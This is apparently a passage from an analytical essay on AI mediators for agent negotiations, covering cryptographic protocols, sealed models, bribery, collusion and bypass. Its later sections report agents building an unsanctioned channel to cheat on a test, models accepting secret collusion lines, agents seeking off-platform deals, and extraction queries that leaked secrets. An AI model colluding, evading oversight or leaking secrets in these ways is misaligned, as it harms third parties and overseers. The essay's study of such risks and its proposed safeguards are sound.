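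Dodis and colleagues proved that in any two-player game, the players can match the payoffs of any correlated equilibrium in this way, and neither can gain more than a negligible amount by departing from the protocol. The theorem assumes that the players can exchange messages before they act, that secure two-party protocols exist, and that neither player has enough computing power to break the encryption. The limit on computing power is essential because, as the mathematician Imre Bárány had shown, two players with unlimited computing power generally cannot replace a mediator by talking to each other. Bárány's own method needs at least four participants.

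Replacing the mediator with a cryptographic protocol is attractive for a person facing a company's agent, because the agent can be far better at negotiating without being any better at breaking encryption. But the protocol can replace only a mediator that advises the players, not one that acts for them, so it cannot produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

The protocol also cannot force anyone to finish. If the firm's agent learns that it must give way, it can break off before the driver's agent learns its own move. The two lorries still meet at the bay, so the driver still has to choose a move. Dodis and colleagues have the other player respond with the move that holds the cheat to the lowest possible payoff. Here the driver would insist, and the firm would get at most 2 instead of the 4 it could have expected by obeying.

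That works only if the firm believes she will do it. At the bay the threat is fairly credible, because a firm that expects her to insist does best to give way. In other games, carrying out the punishment would hurt the punisher too. Game theorists call this an empty threat, and a player who recognises one might cheat anyway. Dodis and colleagues said they could avoid empty threats in most games of interest, but later papers cast doubt on this. Gradwohl, Livne and Rosen, in *Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols*, argued that the usual test for empty threats does not suit players with limited computing power. They proposed a new test and found a protocol that passes it for some mixtures of a game's Nash equilibria. The fair scheme at the loading bay is not such a mixture, because it pays each player 5 and no mixture of Nash equilibria pays both more than 4.67. Hubáček, Nielsen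 and Rosen, in *Limits on the Power of Cryptographic Cheap Talk*, proved that in some two-player games no cryptographic protocol can replace the mediator without empty threats.

Gradwohl and colleagues note that extending their approach beyond two players would raise the problem of collusion, which is likely to matter when one person faces several companies' agents.

### A sealed model as the trusted party

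Cryptographic protocols need an exactly defined task, such as drawing one of three outcomes, so they are of little use for deciding whether a 40-page haulage contract would disturb a street. Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible*, propose giving judgments of this kind to a machine-learning model in a sealed environment. The parties agree beforehand on the model, the question, the form of the inputs and the permitted answers. Each party then submits its private data, and the environment releases only the answer.

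In one of their examples, a regulator wants to know whether a business stores passwords safely, while the business wants to protect its secrets. The model examines the company's code and can answer only "yes" or "no". The city could use the same arrangement for the delivery street. The companies would submit their contract, and the model would report whether it sends lorries past homes at night, without revealing what the companies save.

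The proposal requires three things of the system:

- It keeps no memory of what it has read, so it cannot pass on secrets later or hold a grudge.
- Fixed limits control what goes in and out, and the parties can verify these limits, the model and the question.
- The model is capable of the task and behaves as the parties expect.

Unlike Cognizant's arbiter, such a model exercises judgement. The safeguards are meant to stop it from selling that judgement, since it cannot receive a payment, remember a promise or send a private message. But it still reads what the parties submit, so they may be able to persuade or deceive it.

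Shumailov and colleagues call the guarantees heuristic, and therefore weaker than those of cryptography, which rest on mathematical assumptions. In a small test, they asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, a model from 2024, to check whether every pair of connected points in 1,000 random networks had different colours, and it was right only 35% of the time. Of the colourings it approved, 83% were correct, but it approved only 14% of all the correct ones. The result is weak evidence about current models. However, the model could often write correct code for the check, which suggests using ordinary code for whatever people can state exactly and a model for the rest.

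Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, built a working version that runs language models inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer's hardware that the machine's owner cannot read or alter. The hardware signs a digital fingerprint of the model, its inputs and its output, so a city that agreed to one model could detect whether the companies had switched it for another.

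Models on sealed hardware still gave away secrets in their answers. Duddu and He tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on reading questions, comparisons of private lists and database searches. When they used queries designed to extract secrets, 49% to 100% of the answers revealed protected information. Training the models to resist such queries, and adding a second model that checked every answer and rewrote any that leaked, reduced the rate to between 0% and 4%. The check took about 9 seconds per answer, and a rewrite took another 29.

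Even a 4% leak rate may be too high in a negotiation. If each query had an independent 4% chance of exposing a client's limit, an opponent that asked 20 questions would have a 56% chance of learning it. A yes-or-no answer would reveal much less, which is a reason to keep the permitted outputs short. The true rate for paraphrased secrets may also be higher than reported, because Duddu and He used the same type of model, Qwen3-8B, to remove leaks and to count those that remained. Leaks it failed to remove could also be missing from the count. Their count of secrets repeated word for word doesn't have this problem, and it was just as low.

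Users of the system must trust the company that made the hardware. Apart from some precautions about timing, Duddu and He leave out attacks that infer secrets from side effects of a computation, such as power use. They tested only privacy and the quality of ordinary answers, not bargaining or the detection of harmful contracts.

Someone must also choose the model and run the machine. Shumailov and colleagues say there is no established standard for who should do this, and suggest a neutral host that all participants trust. They assume that somebody has already examined the model for hidden flaws. Full verification works best when the model is public, but attackers can then spend as long as they like searching for inputs that fool it.

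### Rules about which agents may take part

A platform could control which agents enter the bargaining without intervening in it. Madmon and Tennenholtz tested this idea with results from GLEE, a large collection of bargaining games between language models. They imagined two people each choosing one of 13 models to bargain for them, and used the average scores for each pair of models as the payoffs.

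Without a rule, the only equilibrium is for Alice to choose Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Bob to choose Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Alice gets 0.047 and Bob gets 0.026, a total of about 0.073. If the platform permits only Google's Gemini models, except the outdated Gemini 1.5 Flash, Alice picks Gemini 1.5 Pro and Bob picks Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the total rises by 11.26%.

Excluding Gemini 1.5 Flash is essential because, if it stays on the list, there is a second equilibrium in which both choose it, and the total is then lower than with no rule. A platform that got one entry wrong could therefore make the rule harmful.

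Madmon and Tennenholtz also consider vouchers, such as discounts on computing. The platform draws a pair of models at random from a short list, with fixed probabilities, and recommends it to the players. A player can earn a voucher only if both follow the recommendation. No model is banned. This raises the total by 29.6% before deducting the cost of the vouchers, and by about 20% after.

These are calculations from average scores, and nobody observed real companies responding to a ban or a voucher. The models are also old, so this particular list is no longer useful. As in the contract example, the total leaves out third parties.

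The choice of rule can also decide who benefits. In another of their examples, two companies must settle on a format for their agents' messages. Player 1 prefers ordinary language and Player 2 prefers a structured format:

| | Player 2: language | Player 2: structured |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: language** | 5, 3 | −2, −2 |
| **Player 1: structured** | −2, −2 | 3, 5 |

The platform promises a bonus of 8 to any player that uses ordinary language while the other does not. Ordinary language is then each player's best choice whatever the other does, so both use it and the platform never pays the bonus. Player 1 gets 5 and Player 2 gets 3. But the platform could have reversed these payoffs by making the same promise for the structured format, again without paying anything. Choosing between the two formats at random would give each player 4 on average. All three rules produce the same total,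 so a platform that only maximises the total has no reason to prefer the random choice, which is the fair one.

### Who writes the rules

Rules protect only the interests that someone has written into them. If the supermarket chain and the haulage firm used Cognizant's formula for the night contract, the formula would divide their £10,000 a month in half. The residents' £14,000 would not affect the price, because the formula does not include it.

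The city could add a rule that bans lorries from residential streets at night. That would protect the residents until the companies switched to large vans, and then the city would have to update the rule. Like a guard's veto, the ban would block the contract even if the contract saved the companies £20,000 a month, more than the residents would lose.

A charge would handle both cases. If the companies had to pay the residents £14,000 a month for night deliveries, they would do so to save £20,000 but not to save £10,000. The arbiter could collect this charge without any judgement. But somebody has to decide on the £14,000 figure, and both sides have a reason to influence that person. If the charge were £9,000, the companies could run the lorries in the original case and keep £1,000 a month, leaving the residents £5,000 a month worse off.

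Fixed rules therefore shift discretion from the mediator to whoever writes the formula, chooses the sealed model or keeps the list of permitted agents. Cognizant lists "governance" among the ways its arbiter could become a chokepoint, and expects that independent companies trusted by both sides will run such systems. Those companies would decide when to change the code, and the negotiating parties could try to bribe them.

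One rule change may affect every street in the city, so the person who can make it is worth a larger bribe than a mediator that handles a single contract. But a change to published rules is easier to detect than a biased judgement, because anyone can compare the old and new versions. The residents would still need somebody to do this for them.

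## The case that mediators are bought: bribery and collusion

Whether a mediator judges each case or applies fixed rules, someone has power over the outcome, and the companies would pay to influence how it is used. Economists have studied this problem for decades, mostly in governments and firms. Applying their findings to an AI mediator takes further argument, because a bribe may not motivate software.

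### Regulators and the industries they regulate

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler argued that industries usually obtain the regulation that governs them, and that it mainly serves their interests. Economists now call this regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used that phrase in the article.

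Stigler lists four things that an industry may want from the state: subsidies, barriers against new rivals, measures that weaken substitutes (butter producers would like to suppress margarine), and fixed prices. Cash subsidies are often the least attractive, because new firms enter the industry to claim a share. He uses this to explain why American oil refiners sought import limits instead. By his figures, the limits cost consumers at least $5 billion a year, yet the industry would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash. A captured regulator can therefore do much more harm than its favour is worth to the industry.

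A large company that bargains through AI agents might ask a mediator for barriers against its rivals instead of lenient decisions. It could ask for a certification test so expensive that small competitors and residents' groups could not get their agents approved. Stigler expected every industry with enough political power to seek similar barriers. The US Civil Aeronautics Board, for example, did not allow a single new major airline between its creation in 1938 and 1971.

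He tested his theory on lorries, which were taking short-distance freight from American railways in the early 1930s. Texas and Louisiana limited a lorry's load to 7,000 pounds if it served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the railway, but to 14,000 pounds if it served only one. Across the country, states set higher weight limits where farmers owned more lorries, railways mostly carried freight over long distances, and roads were better. These three factors explain about half the variation in the limits for four-wheel lorries and a quarter for six-wheel ones.

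This is good evidence that organised interests influenced the rules, but weaker evidence that any one industry controlled them. Farmers and railways had opposing interests, and road quality is a public concern. Stigler calls all three factors statistically significant, but his figures for six-wheel lorries do not support this for road quality.

In his account, consumers put up with such rules because voting on every issue would be too burdensome, so they elect representatives with wide discretion. ProMarket (2021), a publication of the Stigler Center at the University of Chicago, adds that he took from the economist Mancur Olson the idea that small, compact groups organise more easily.

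The delivery street has the same problem. Suppose checking the mediator's decisions costs £600 a month. The 100 households would otherwise lose £14,000 a month between them, so the checks are a good investment for the group. But no single household loses more than £500, so none would pay for the checks alone. The two companies gain £5,000 each from the night contract, and either would pay several times £600 to influence the mediator.

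Even sympathetic readers think Stigler overclaimed, and an appreciation in ProMarket lists this as his article's first weakness. ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) finds the evidence of political distortion overwhelming, but denies that regulation is always worse than the problem it addresses. Capture is better understood as a risk that depends on what the parties stand to gain from it and how easily they can pay for it.

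### The price of an honest report

Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985) gave economists a way to analyse that risk. Its model has three levels: a principal, a supervisor who gathers information for the principal, and an agent who does the work. In the main example, a worker makes parts, and an engineer inspects a sample and tells the firm how many are faulty.

If the firm can see every payment, it can pay the engineer a fixed wage. The engineer then gains nothing by lying, and the firm can reduce the worker's pay when there are many faults. But if the worker can pay the engineer secretly, the two will agree to hide the faults and share the pay the worker would have lost. In this example, where the firm itself observes only delivery, the engineer becomes useless to it.

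Bribes usually lose some of their value before they reach the recipient, which gives the principal a chance to outbid them. Suppose the supermarket chain and the haulage firm agree a one-month contract, and the mediator finds a clause in it allowing night deliveries. The companies gain £10,000 if the mediator hides the clause. Any bribe would go to the mediator's operator, the company that runs it. To disguise the bribe, the companies have to pass it through a sham consultancy agreement that wastes 40% of the money, so a £10,000 bribe is worth £6,000 to the operator.

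The city must therefore offer the operator more than £6,000 for a truthful report. If three contracts in ten contain a night clause, these payments cost the city an average of about 0.3 × £6,000 = £1,800 per contract. They save the residents an average of 0.3 × £14,000 = £4,200, so they are worthwhile.

The frequency of night clauses does not decide whether the reward is worthwhile, because the city pays only when there is something to report. Let G be the companies' gain from silence, s the share of a bribe that survives, and H the harm to the residents. Leaving aside the cost of setting up the scheme, the reward is worth paying if

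s × G < H

Since s cannot be greater than 1, this is true of every contract that costs the residents more than it gains the companies.

A reward also creates an opportunity for fraud. The companies could add a night clause they do not need, let the mediator report it, and share the reward. To prevent this, the city could fine the companies for each valid report. But a fine gives them more reason to buy the mediator's silence, so the reward has to rise too.

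With a fine of £6,000, the companies would gain £16,000 from the operator's silence. The most they could profitably offer as a bribe would be worth £9,600 to the operator, so a reward of £9,700 would be worth more. If the operator instead gave the companies the whole reward in return for a staged clause, they would receive £5,820 after losses, which is less than the fine. Neither fraud would work, and the fine would cover most of the reward.

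This works only because bribes lose value. If they kept their full value, the reward would have to exceed the fine by more than £10,000 to secure honesty, but stay below the fine to prevent staged clauses. No reward can do both, which is one way to explain why the engineer in Tirole's example doesn't help. Laws that make bribes harder to disguise therefore deter the timid and also reduce the reward needed to secure honesty.

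The scheme also depends on the city's estimate of what the companies gain, which they have a strong reason to keep secret. If the night route really saved them £20,000, a bribe could be worth £12,000 to the operator, and the £6,000 reward would be too small. The city would then receive no reports and might conclude that the companies had stopped using night clauses.

Rewards may also tempt an operator to invent violations or to threaten the companies with a false report unless they pay. Tirole mentions a similar danger in workplaces, where a supervisor can blackmail employees by threatening to dismiss them. The city should therefore pay only for evidence that somebody else can check, such as the text of the clause.

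### Penalties, audits and liability

Instead of paying the operator to be honest, the city could require a deposit that the operator loses if an audit finds a hidden clause. If audits catch one hidden clause in four, a deposit of just over £24,000 makes the expected loss from staying silent more than £6,000, which outweighs the bribe.

But the auditor may also be open to bribery. Tirole notes that a special police corps to check on the police does not solve everything, and asks, "Who will take care of the caretakers?" Each extra layer gives the companies one more person to try to bribe. An extra layer still helps if the companies have to bribe every layer to succeed, or cannot know in advance who will carry out the audit.

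Making the mediator's operator liable for the outcome is another way to protect against bribery. Tirole identifies one case in which secret payments do no damage, where the supervisor bears the whole financial result of the agent's work and does not mind the risk. The operator could come close to this by agreeing to pay the residents £14,000 for any month in which lorries use the street at night. A £6,000 bribe would not cover that payment. The residents would also know when it was due without inspecting the contract, because they would hear the lorries.

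This is much less useful for harms that are hard to observe or that appear years later. The operator must also have the money to pay, so the city might require it to buy insurance. The insurer would then have its own reason to check that the mediator is honest.

### Favours and long relationships

Cash leaves evidence, so Tirole expects most hidden payments to take other forms. Defence contractors give jobs to officials who have dealt with them, and can always claim to have hired them for their talent. The foremen whom the sociologist Michel Crozier studied in French state enterprises tended to take their workers' side. In return, the workers kept the workshop peaceful and blamed higher management when things went wrong. Tirole says his own evidence is casual, but the examples show why a ban on payments would not be enough.

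Courts won't enforce this kind of deal, so it usually depends on the two sides meeting again. The agent knows what the supervisor has seen and can tell whether the supervisor kept quiet, while the principal may need years to notice a pattern.

Organisations can respond by rotating supervisors. Tirole's examples are civil servants who move between posts and consultants who work for a firm only briefly. The delivery contract shows how rotation could work for mediators. Suppose the city offers £3,000 for a truthful report, and the companies promise the operator a later favour that costs them £5,000 and is worth just over £3,000 to the operator. The operator has to hide the clause before receiving the favour, and once the contract has gone through, the companies could save £5,000 by breaking their promise.

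They will keep it only if they expect to gain enough from future cooperation. Each hidden clause leaves them with £10,000 − £5,000 = £5,000, and three contracts in ten contain one, so future cooperation is worth £1,500 per contract. The favour is worth paying only if they expect at least 3.3 more contracts with the same operator. If they have 20 contracts ahead and the city assigns each to one of ten operators at random, they can expect only two with this one, so the operator should not believe them.

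Rotation would fail as a protection if operators shared information, because the companies could then build a reputation for rewarding anyone who helped them. Replacing a mediator with a new copy of itself would not count as rotation if the same operator still received the favour. Rotation also has a drawback, since a mediator that knows an industry well is better at spotting problems in a contract.

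Other safeguards cost money too. Stigler cites a finding that natural gas sold across state lines in America cost 5% to 6% more than gas sold within a state, because official reviews added expense and delay.

Tirole also expects organisations to respond to collusion by adopting impersonal rules. Higher levels cannot trust what supervisors tell them, so they leave supervisors with little to decide. A foreman may have no power to let a worker take the day off, even when he alone knows the reason is good. This is an argument for using an arbiter, but the drawback is that the rules ignore information an honest mediator would have used.

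### When the negotiating agents collude with each other

The companies' agents may be able to mislead the city without bribing anyone. Suppose the city wants to know how much the night route saves. It asks the two agents separately and fines both companies if the answers differ. An agent that expects the other to tell the truth does best to tell the truth as well. But if the agents can talk beforehand, they can agree to give the same false figure, such as £2,000, and avoid the fine.

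Standard theory usually assumes that such side deals are unenforceable or that the principal can prevent them for free. Laffont and Martimort drop these assumptions in *Collusion under Asymmetric Information* (1997). In their model, the agents can communicate and make a side deal, but each still has information the other lacks. They work out which contracts are collusion-proof, both when the principal must offer every agent the same terms and when it can treat them differently.

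Collusion is harder when the colluders keep secrets from each other, because they have to bargain first. Each may exaggerate how much it will lose by lying, to get a larger share of the proceeds, and the deal may fall through, as it can between a buyer and a seller who hide their limits. Che and Kim report Laffont and Martimort's most encouraging result, which concerns procurement and public goods. If the agents' private information is uncorrelated, so that knowing one agent's secret doesn't help predict the other's, the principal can prevent collusion at no cost. Che and Kim add that nobody knows how far designers can exploit the difficulty of colluding.

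The city's cross-check, by contrast, works only because both agents know the same figure, which also makes it easy for them to agree on a false one. AI agents may also have fewer secrets from each other than human negotiators do, since two agents could exchange their complete records, or each could run the other's program to see what it would do. Laffont and Martimort did not test this, but the theory suggests that their result is less reassuring when the colluders are software.

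### Bribes that cost nothing

The companies in all these examples have to pay for what they get, but *K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2004) shows that a party whose promises are credible can sometimes control a game without paying anybody.

The party in Monderer and Tennenholtz's model can only promise payments that depend on what the players do. It cannot change the rules, forbid a move or fine anyone. It must be able to observe the players' moves, and they must trust it to pay. The model's only assumption about how players choose is that none of them will make a dominated move, meaning one that is never better than some alternative and is sometimes worse.

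The letter k stands for the largest total that the party may actually have to pay. For an outcome z in which every player makes one definite move, the lowest possible k is

k(z) = Σᵢ maxₓ [Uᵢ(x, z₋ᵢ) − Uᵢ(zᵢ, z₋ᵢ)]

Here Uᵢ is player i's payoff, zᵢ is that player's move in the chosen outcome, z₋ᵢ is everyone else's moves, and x is any move player i could make instead. The bracketed expression is what player i would gain by switching to x while everyone else's moves stay the same, and the formula adds up each player's largest such gain. In a Nash equilibrium, no player gains by switching alone, so the price is zero. The party still makes promises, but they apply only to situations that never arise.

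The platform in the last section used this method to bring two companies' agents to the same format. It promised a bonus of 8 that it never had to pay. Madmon and Tennenholtz show that the promise works because it raises the payoff for being the only player to use ordinary language from −2 to 6, which is more than either player would get by switching to the structured format.

An honest platform can help the two players a lot by getting them to agree on a format, which gives them a total payoff of 8. If they instead chose independently, each randomizing in equilibrium proportions, they would often choose different formats, and their total payoff would average only 1.83.

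But the same promise would work for a company that charges for every word its language models process. The company would earn more if both players used ordinary language, so it could offer the bonus purely for profit. Player 2 would get 3 instead of the 5 it could have had under the structured format, and there would be no payment for an investigator to find. Monderer and Tennenholtz say that the party may act for the community or for its own benefit.

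A free bribe could also defeat a panel of mediators. Suppose three mediators vote on whether the night contract is harmful. The city cannot tell who is right, so it pays £3,000 to the operator of each mediator that votes with the majority. The companies then promise £6,000, worth £3,600 after losses, to any operator whose mediator votes "harmless" and is outvoted. The table shows what one operator gets.

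| The other two votes | Its mediator votes "harmful" | Its mediator votes "harmless" |
|---|---|---|
| Both "harmful" | £3,000 | £3,600 |
| One of each | £3,000 | £3,000 |
| Both "harmless" | £0 | £3,000 |

Voting "harmless" is never worse and is better in two of the three cases. If the operators control the votes and care only about money, all three mediators will vote "harmless", and because none is outvoted, the companies pay nothing.

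The operators could not easily escape by acting together. Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz prove that a free promise is secure against groups of players exactly when the chosen outcome is already a strong equilibrium. The unanimous vote for "harmless" meets that condition because the city never pays any operator more than £3,000, so no group can do better by switching.

### How several mediators can help

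The panel failed because the city paid for agreement, so a unanimous lie paid as well as the truth. The city could pay for evidence instead. Suppose it offers a single prize for proof of a night clause, split among the mediators that produce it. If the other two mediators stayed silent, an operator could collect the whole prize by having its own mediator report the clause.

According to the formula, the companies must now give the three operators a total of three times the prize. With a prize of £2,100, the operators must receive £6,300, which would cost the companies £10,500 including losses. The companies gain only £10,000 from silence, so they will not pay. A single mediator would have needed a reward of more than £6,000, so the panel cuts the cost of keeping mediators honest by almost two-thirds, not counting the cost of running two more mediators.

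This saving depends on the operators being unable to make a joint deal. If all three could bind themselves to stay silent, they would take a bribe worth £6,000 over a prize of £2,100. The city should therefore choose operators with separate owners. It should probably choose different models too, since three copies of one model are likely to respond to an offer in the same way.

A briber also has to be able to check that the mediator did what it was paid to do. A public record of how each mediator voted would help the residents notice a biased one, but it would also let the companies confirm that a bribe had worked. Elections use secret ballots partly for this reason. The city could publish each decision and the evidence for it, but show the individual votes only to an auditor. A unanimous decision would still reveal how everybody voted. Records of the operators' income, owners and other contracts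 would not help a briber check votes, so the city can publish those in full.

Finally, the operators must believe that the companies will pay. Courts do not normally enforce bribes, but the companies could make their promise as credible as a legal one by locking the money in a program that releases it automatically when the condition is met.

### What there is to offer an AI mediator

The simplest bribe goes to the people around the mediator, such as its operator, who wants money, computing power and future business. Madmon and Tennenholtz suggest that platforms could steer companies' choices by adjusting what they charge for the use of AI models, since they already meter it. A supplier could also hide a bribe in its prices. A £6,000 discount on computing would look like an ordinary reward for a large customer, much as an official's new job can look like a reward for talent.

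The city can reduce the value of such a bribe by choosing the model and writing the instructions itself, and hiring another company only to run the sealed hardware. The digital fingerprints described in the last section would then show whether that company had replaced the model. If no contract can take effect without the mediator's signature, switching the mediator off would not help the companies either. A competitor might still pay the operator to make the mediator fail so that their deal is delayed.

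Companies that choose their own mediators can get lenient ones without bribery, by replacing those that are strict. Suppose half of the available mediators are strict and report every night clause, the other half report none, and companies replace any mediator that reports one. If three in ten contracts contain such a clause, a strict mediator has a 17% chance (0.7⁵) of still being in use after five contracts. By then, only about one in seven of the original mediators still in use would be strict, even though none had changed its behaviour or accepted a bribe. The city could prevent this by assigning mediators at random.

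Training could have a similar effect on a single mediator. Its developers may reward it for closing deals or for good ratings from the parties. The companies' agents could then give high ratings after lenient decisions and complain about strict ones, as Crozier's workers made life easier for a helpful foreman. Training would adjust the mediator towards whatever earned high ratings, even if it didn't understand the arrangement or want the ratings. Its developers could avoid this by ignoring the parties' ratings and judging it by what later happened to the residents.

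To bribe the mediator itself, an agent would have to offer something that the mediator's goals make valuable. If its developers had trained it to reach as many settlements as possible, an agent could promise to accept its next ten proposals in exchange for one favourable decision. A mediator without memory, like the sealed model in the last section, could not hold the agent to that promise, but it would also forget which agents had lied to it before.

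Some mediators may want nothing that anyone could offer them. They would resemble the engineer in Tirole's honest case, who earns a fixed wage and has no reason to lie. But rewards for honesty would not influence them either, so any such payment would have to go to the operator.

A bribe might influence even a model that gains nothing from it. Language models learn from human writing, which includes many accounts of people accepting and refusing bribes, so the words of an offer alone could change a model's decision. In that case, larger rewards and heavier penalties would not make the model more honest.

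An experiment could separate the two effects. Researchers would give a mediator the same contracts with no offer, with an irrelevant message of the same length, with an obviously worthless offer, and with credible offers of different sizes. If the mediator hid more clauses as the credible offers grew, it would be responding to incentives. If a worthless offer worked just as well, it would be vulnerable to persuasion instead. Researchers would need about 430 contracts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in hidden clauses from 5% to 10%.

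## Whether agents can go around the mediator

In the designs by Ivanov and colleagues and by McAleer and colleagues, players choose whether to delegate to the mediator, and it works for those who do. The residents of the delivery street have no moves to delegate or withhold, so the mediator will ignore their losses unless its designers add them to its goal.

Adding those losses creates another problem, because the companies' agents may then do better without the mediator.

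### The gain from dealing directly

Suppose the supermarket's agent (A) and the haulage firm's agent (B) are planning a route through a different street. Under Deal X, the lorries run between two and five in the morning. Under Deal Y, they stop at eleven at night. The table shows each side's monthly gain or loss in thousands of pounds.

| | A | B | Residents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Deal X** | 5 | 5 | −8 | 2 |
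| **Deal Y** | 3 | 3 | −2 | 4 |
| **No deal** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A mediator that counts only A's and B's payoffs picks X, which earns them 10 together, over Y, which earns them 6. If the mediator counts everyone's payoffs, it picks Y because the total is higher, but A and B can then bypass it and agree on X directly, and each gains 2.

Neither agent can do this alone, since a deal needs both, so deal Y is a mediated equilibrium. It isn't a strong one, because A and B both gain by leaving together. Once they have left, the mediator can't punish them, because it then acts only for the residents. Training the mediator to make joining worthwhile, as Ivanov and colleagues did, would push it back to deal X, the only deal that gives A and B as much as they could get without the mediator.

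The city could fine the companies for direct deals. Let q be the chance that it detects one and F the fine on each company. If the companies care only about their average gain, and keep what they earned from X, the fine deters them when

q × F > 2, or F > 2 / q

At a 25% chance of detection, the fine must exceed £8,000, which is more than either company earns from the deal. Night lorries are easy to hear, so the chance would probably be much higher and the fine could be lower. For a harm that the city detects only 5% of the time, the fine must exceed £40,000. If the city can fine only one of the companies, perhaps because the other is abroad, the fine at a 25% chance of detection must exceed £16,000, since the company it can't fine could pay the other to take the risk.

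A mediator that protects the residents better needs heavier fines to support it:

| What the mediator insists on | A and B each get | Residents get | Gain from bypass, each | Fine needed at 25% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deal Y | 3 | −2 | 2 | over 8 |
| Deal Y, with the companies compensating the residents | 2 | 0 | 3 | over 12 |
| No deal | 0 | 0 | 5 | over 20 |

The threat of bypass can also harm the residents even if nobody carries it out. Suppose the fine is only 4, so a direct deal costs each company an average of 1. A and B will reject any mediated deal that pays them less than 4 each. To stop them from bypassing it, the mediator might let the lorries run until one in the morning. Each company would get 4, and the residents would lose 4.5, more than twice as much as under Y.

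### Evidence that agents use private channels

Companies' computer systems often can't deal with each other directly because they use different formats. Marro and Torr (2025), in *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens*, argue that AI agents can overcome this by translating between formats and operating interfaces built for humans. They welcome the change because it makes users less dependent on closed platforms. It would also make negotiating agents less dependent on a mediator. *The Agentic Economy* (2025) similarly suggests that agents able to communicate freely could find each other and negotiate without a platform. Both papers make predictions, so they show that bypassing a mediator could become easy, but not that agents would choose to do it.

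*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the clearest case of agents making a channel that nobody gave them. It found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, meant to be isolated from one another, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board. The agents were trying to cheat on a test and had no mediator to avoid, so the incident is better evidence of what agents can do when they want to cooperate than of how they would bargain.

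In a laboratory study, *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered 12 language models a private line to one other player in a four-player game. They described the line as secret and unfair to the other players, and the models were free to refuse it. Ten of the 12 accepted every time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B always refused, but when the researchers described the same line neutrally, Claude accepted every offer and Qwen accepted 58%. Four newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, also refused the line when it was described as unfair but accepted it when it was described neutrally.

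Much of this may be a general readiness to accept any offer. The ten models that took the unfair tools also accepted 95% to 100% of tools that were open to all players on equal terms. When the offer included a warning about the ethics of the private line, acceptance among the eight larger models fell to between 0% and 3%. That is encouraging for a company that wants its agent to stay with the mediator, but an agent proposing a direct deal has no reason to include such a warning.

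The line opened only if both players agreed. GPT-4.1 accepted every offer but often invited Claude, which refused, so only 30% of its lines opened. Similarly, one agent that refused to deal directly would block Deal X. But the companies choose their own agents, so a company that wanted X could avoid models that refuse.

Zeng and Rudzicz measured how a private line between two players affects the others, using four small open-weight models. In one of the games, players lay cards face down and may lie about them, and the next player can challenge the claim. Once two players had a private line, they challenged claims 31% of the time instead of 98%, and their average score rose from 10 to 32 points a game. Rewards became less equal across the four players. A private line can therefore benefit the players who share it and leave the others worse off, although larger models might use it differently.

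The evidence is weaker in *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), where the agents had less temptation. The study gave 19 models tasks in which all the agents were supposed to work towards a common goal, such as sharing out work in a software team. The researchers added a private channel between two agents without telling them to use it against anyone. In 11 of the 19 models, the pair did better relative to the other agents than it had without the channel. This is weak evidence of an effect, because if the channel had none and each model were equally likely to show a rise or a fall, 11 or more would show a rise about a third of the time. When the researchers told the pair to maximise its own joint reward, 15 models showed a rise, which would happen by chance only about 1% of the time.

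Agents with an incentive to favour each other are therefore a much clearer danger than agents with only the opportunity to do so. A and B have that incentive under Deal X. Nakamura and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of secrecy from that of having an extra way to communicate.

Requests to leave an official channel also turn up in ordinary trading, though nobody has measured how often. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulated three second-hand markets, each with 100 AI agents trading for 30 simulated days. The agents had instructions to trade honestly and keep personal information private. The researchers recorded 2,889 attempts at a type of failure that includes asking to pay or talk off the platform. The same category includes sharing a phone number or address and sending a photo without the privacy setting, so the figure doesn't measure how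 often agents tried to leave the platform. The agents could act only through the platform's tools, so none could have completed a deal elsewhere.

### What could make the mediator unavoidable

**Legal invalidity.** A law could make a contract void unless the mediator has signed it, but courts could apply that law only if somebody brought a case. A and B both gain from Deal X every month, so each can keep its side of the bargain without a court's help and stop if the other cheats. The law would matter more if one side had to spend money first. A haulage firm that had to buy ten lorries for the night route would hesitate if the supermarket could drop the deal the next month.

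The law becomes stronger if the city can cancel the direct deals it detects before they pay anything. At a 25% chance of detection, each company would then average 0.75 × 5 = 3.75 from attempting X, compared with 3 from signing Y. A fine of just over 3 would deter them, compared with over 8 without cancellation. Above a 40% chance of detection, the city would need no fine at all. But this works only if the companies can't return to the mediator and sign Y after the city cancels X, because otherwise they lose nothing by trying X first.

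Most of the cost falls on harmless contracts. Replacing X with Y raises the total by £2,000 a month. If one contract in 20 presents a choice like this, and each contract lasts a month, compulsory mediation is worthwhile overall only if it costs less than £100 a contract. A company that regretted a harmless deal could also use the missing signature to get out of it. The law could exempt contracts unlikely to affect outsiders, but officials would then have to decide which contracts those are and check that companies had not mislabelled the rest.

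**Control of payments or signing keys.** A bank could refuse to move money without the mediator's approval, or a contracting system could require the mediator's digital key as well as the two companies' keys. The bank or the system's operator could then stop a deal before it started, instead of punishing the companies afterwards. However, Deal X may not need any payment that the bank would notice. Each company gains by running its own business more cheaply, and the two could settle any difference between them through other business.

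The main drawback is that everyone depends on one service. If the mediator fails, every deal stops, including those that would help the residents. McAleer and colleagues warn that central control concentrates power in one agent and can leave the whole system open to attack. A mediator that nobody can avoid is also worth a larger bribe, for the reasons given in the last section.

The city could control the lorries instead of the contract by putting a barrier across the street that opens at night only for vehicles the mediator has cleared. This would give the mediator a veto over carrying out the deal, however and wherever A and B had made it. The city would have to pay for the barrier, maintain it, and let ambulances through.

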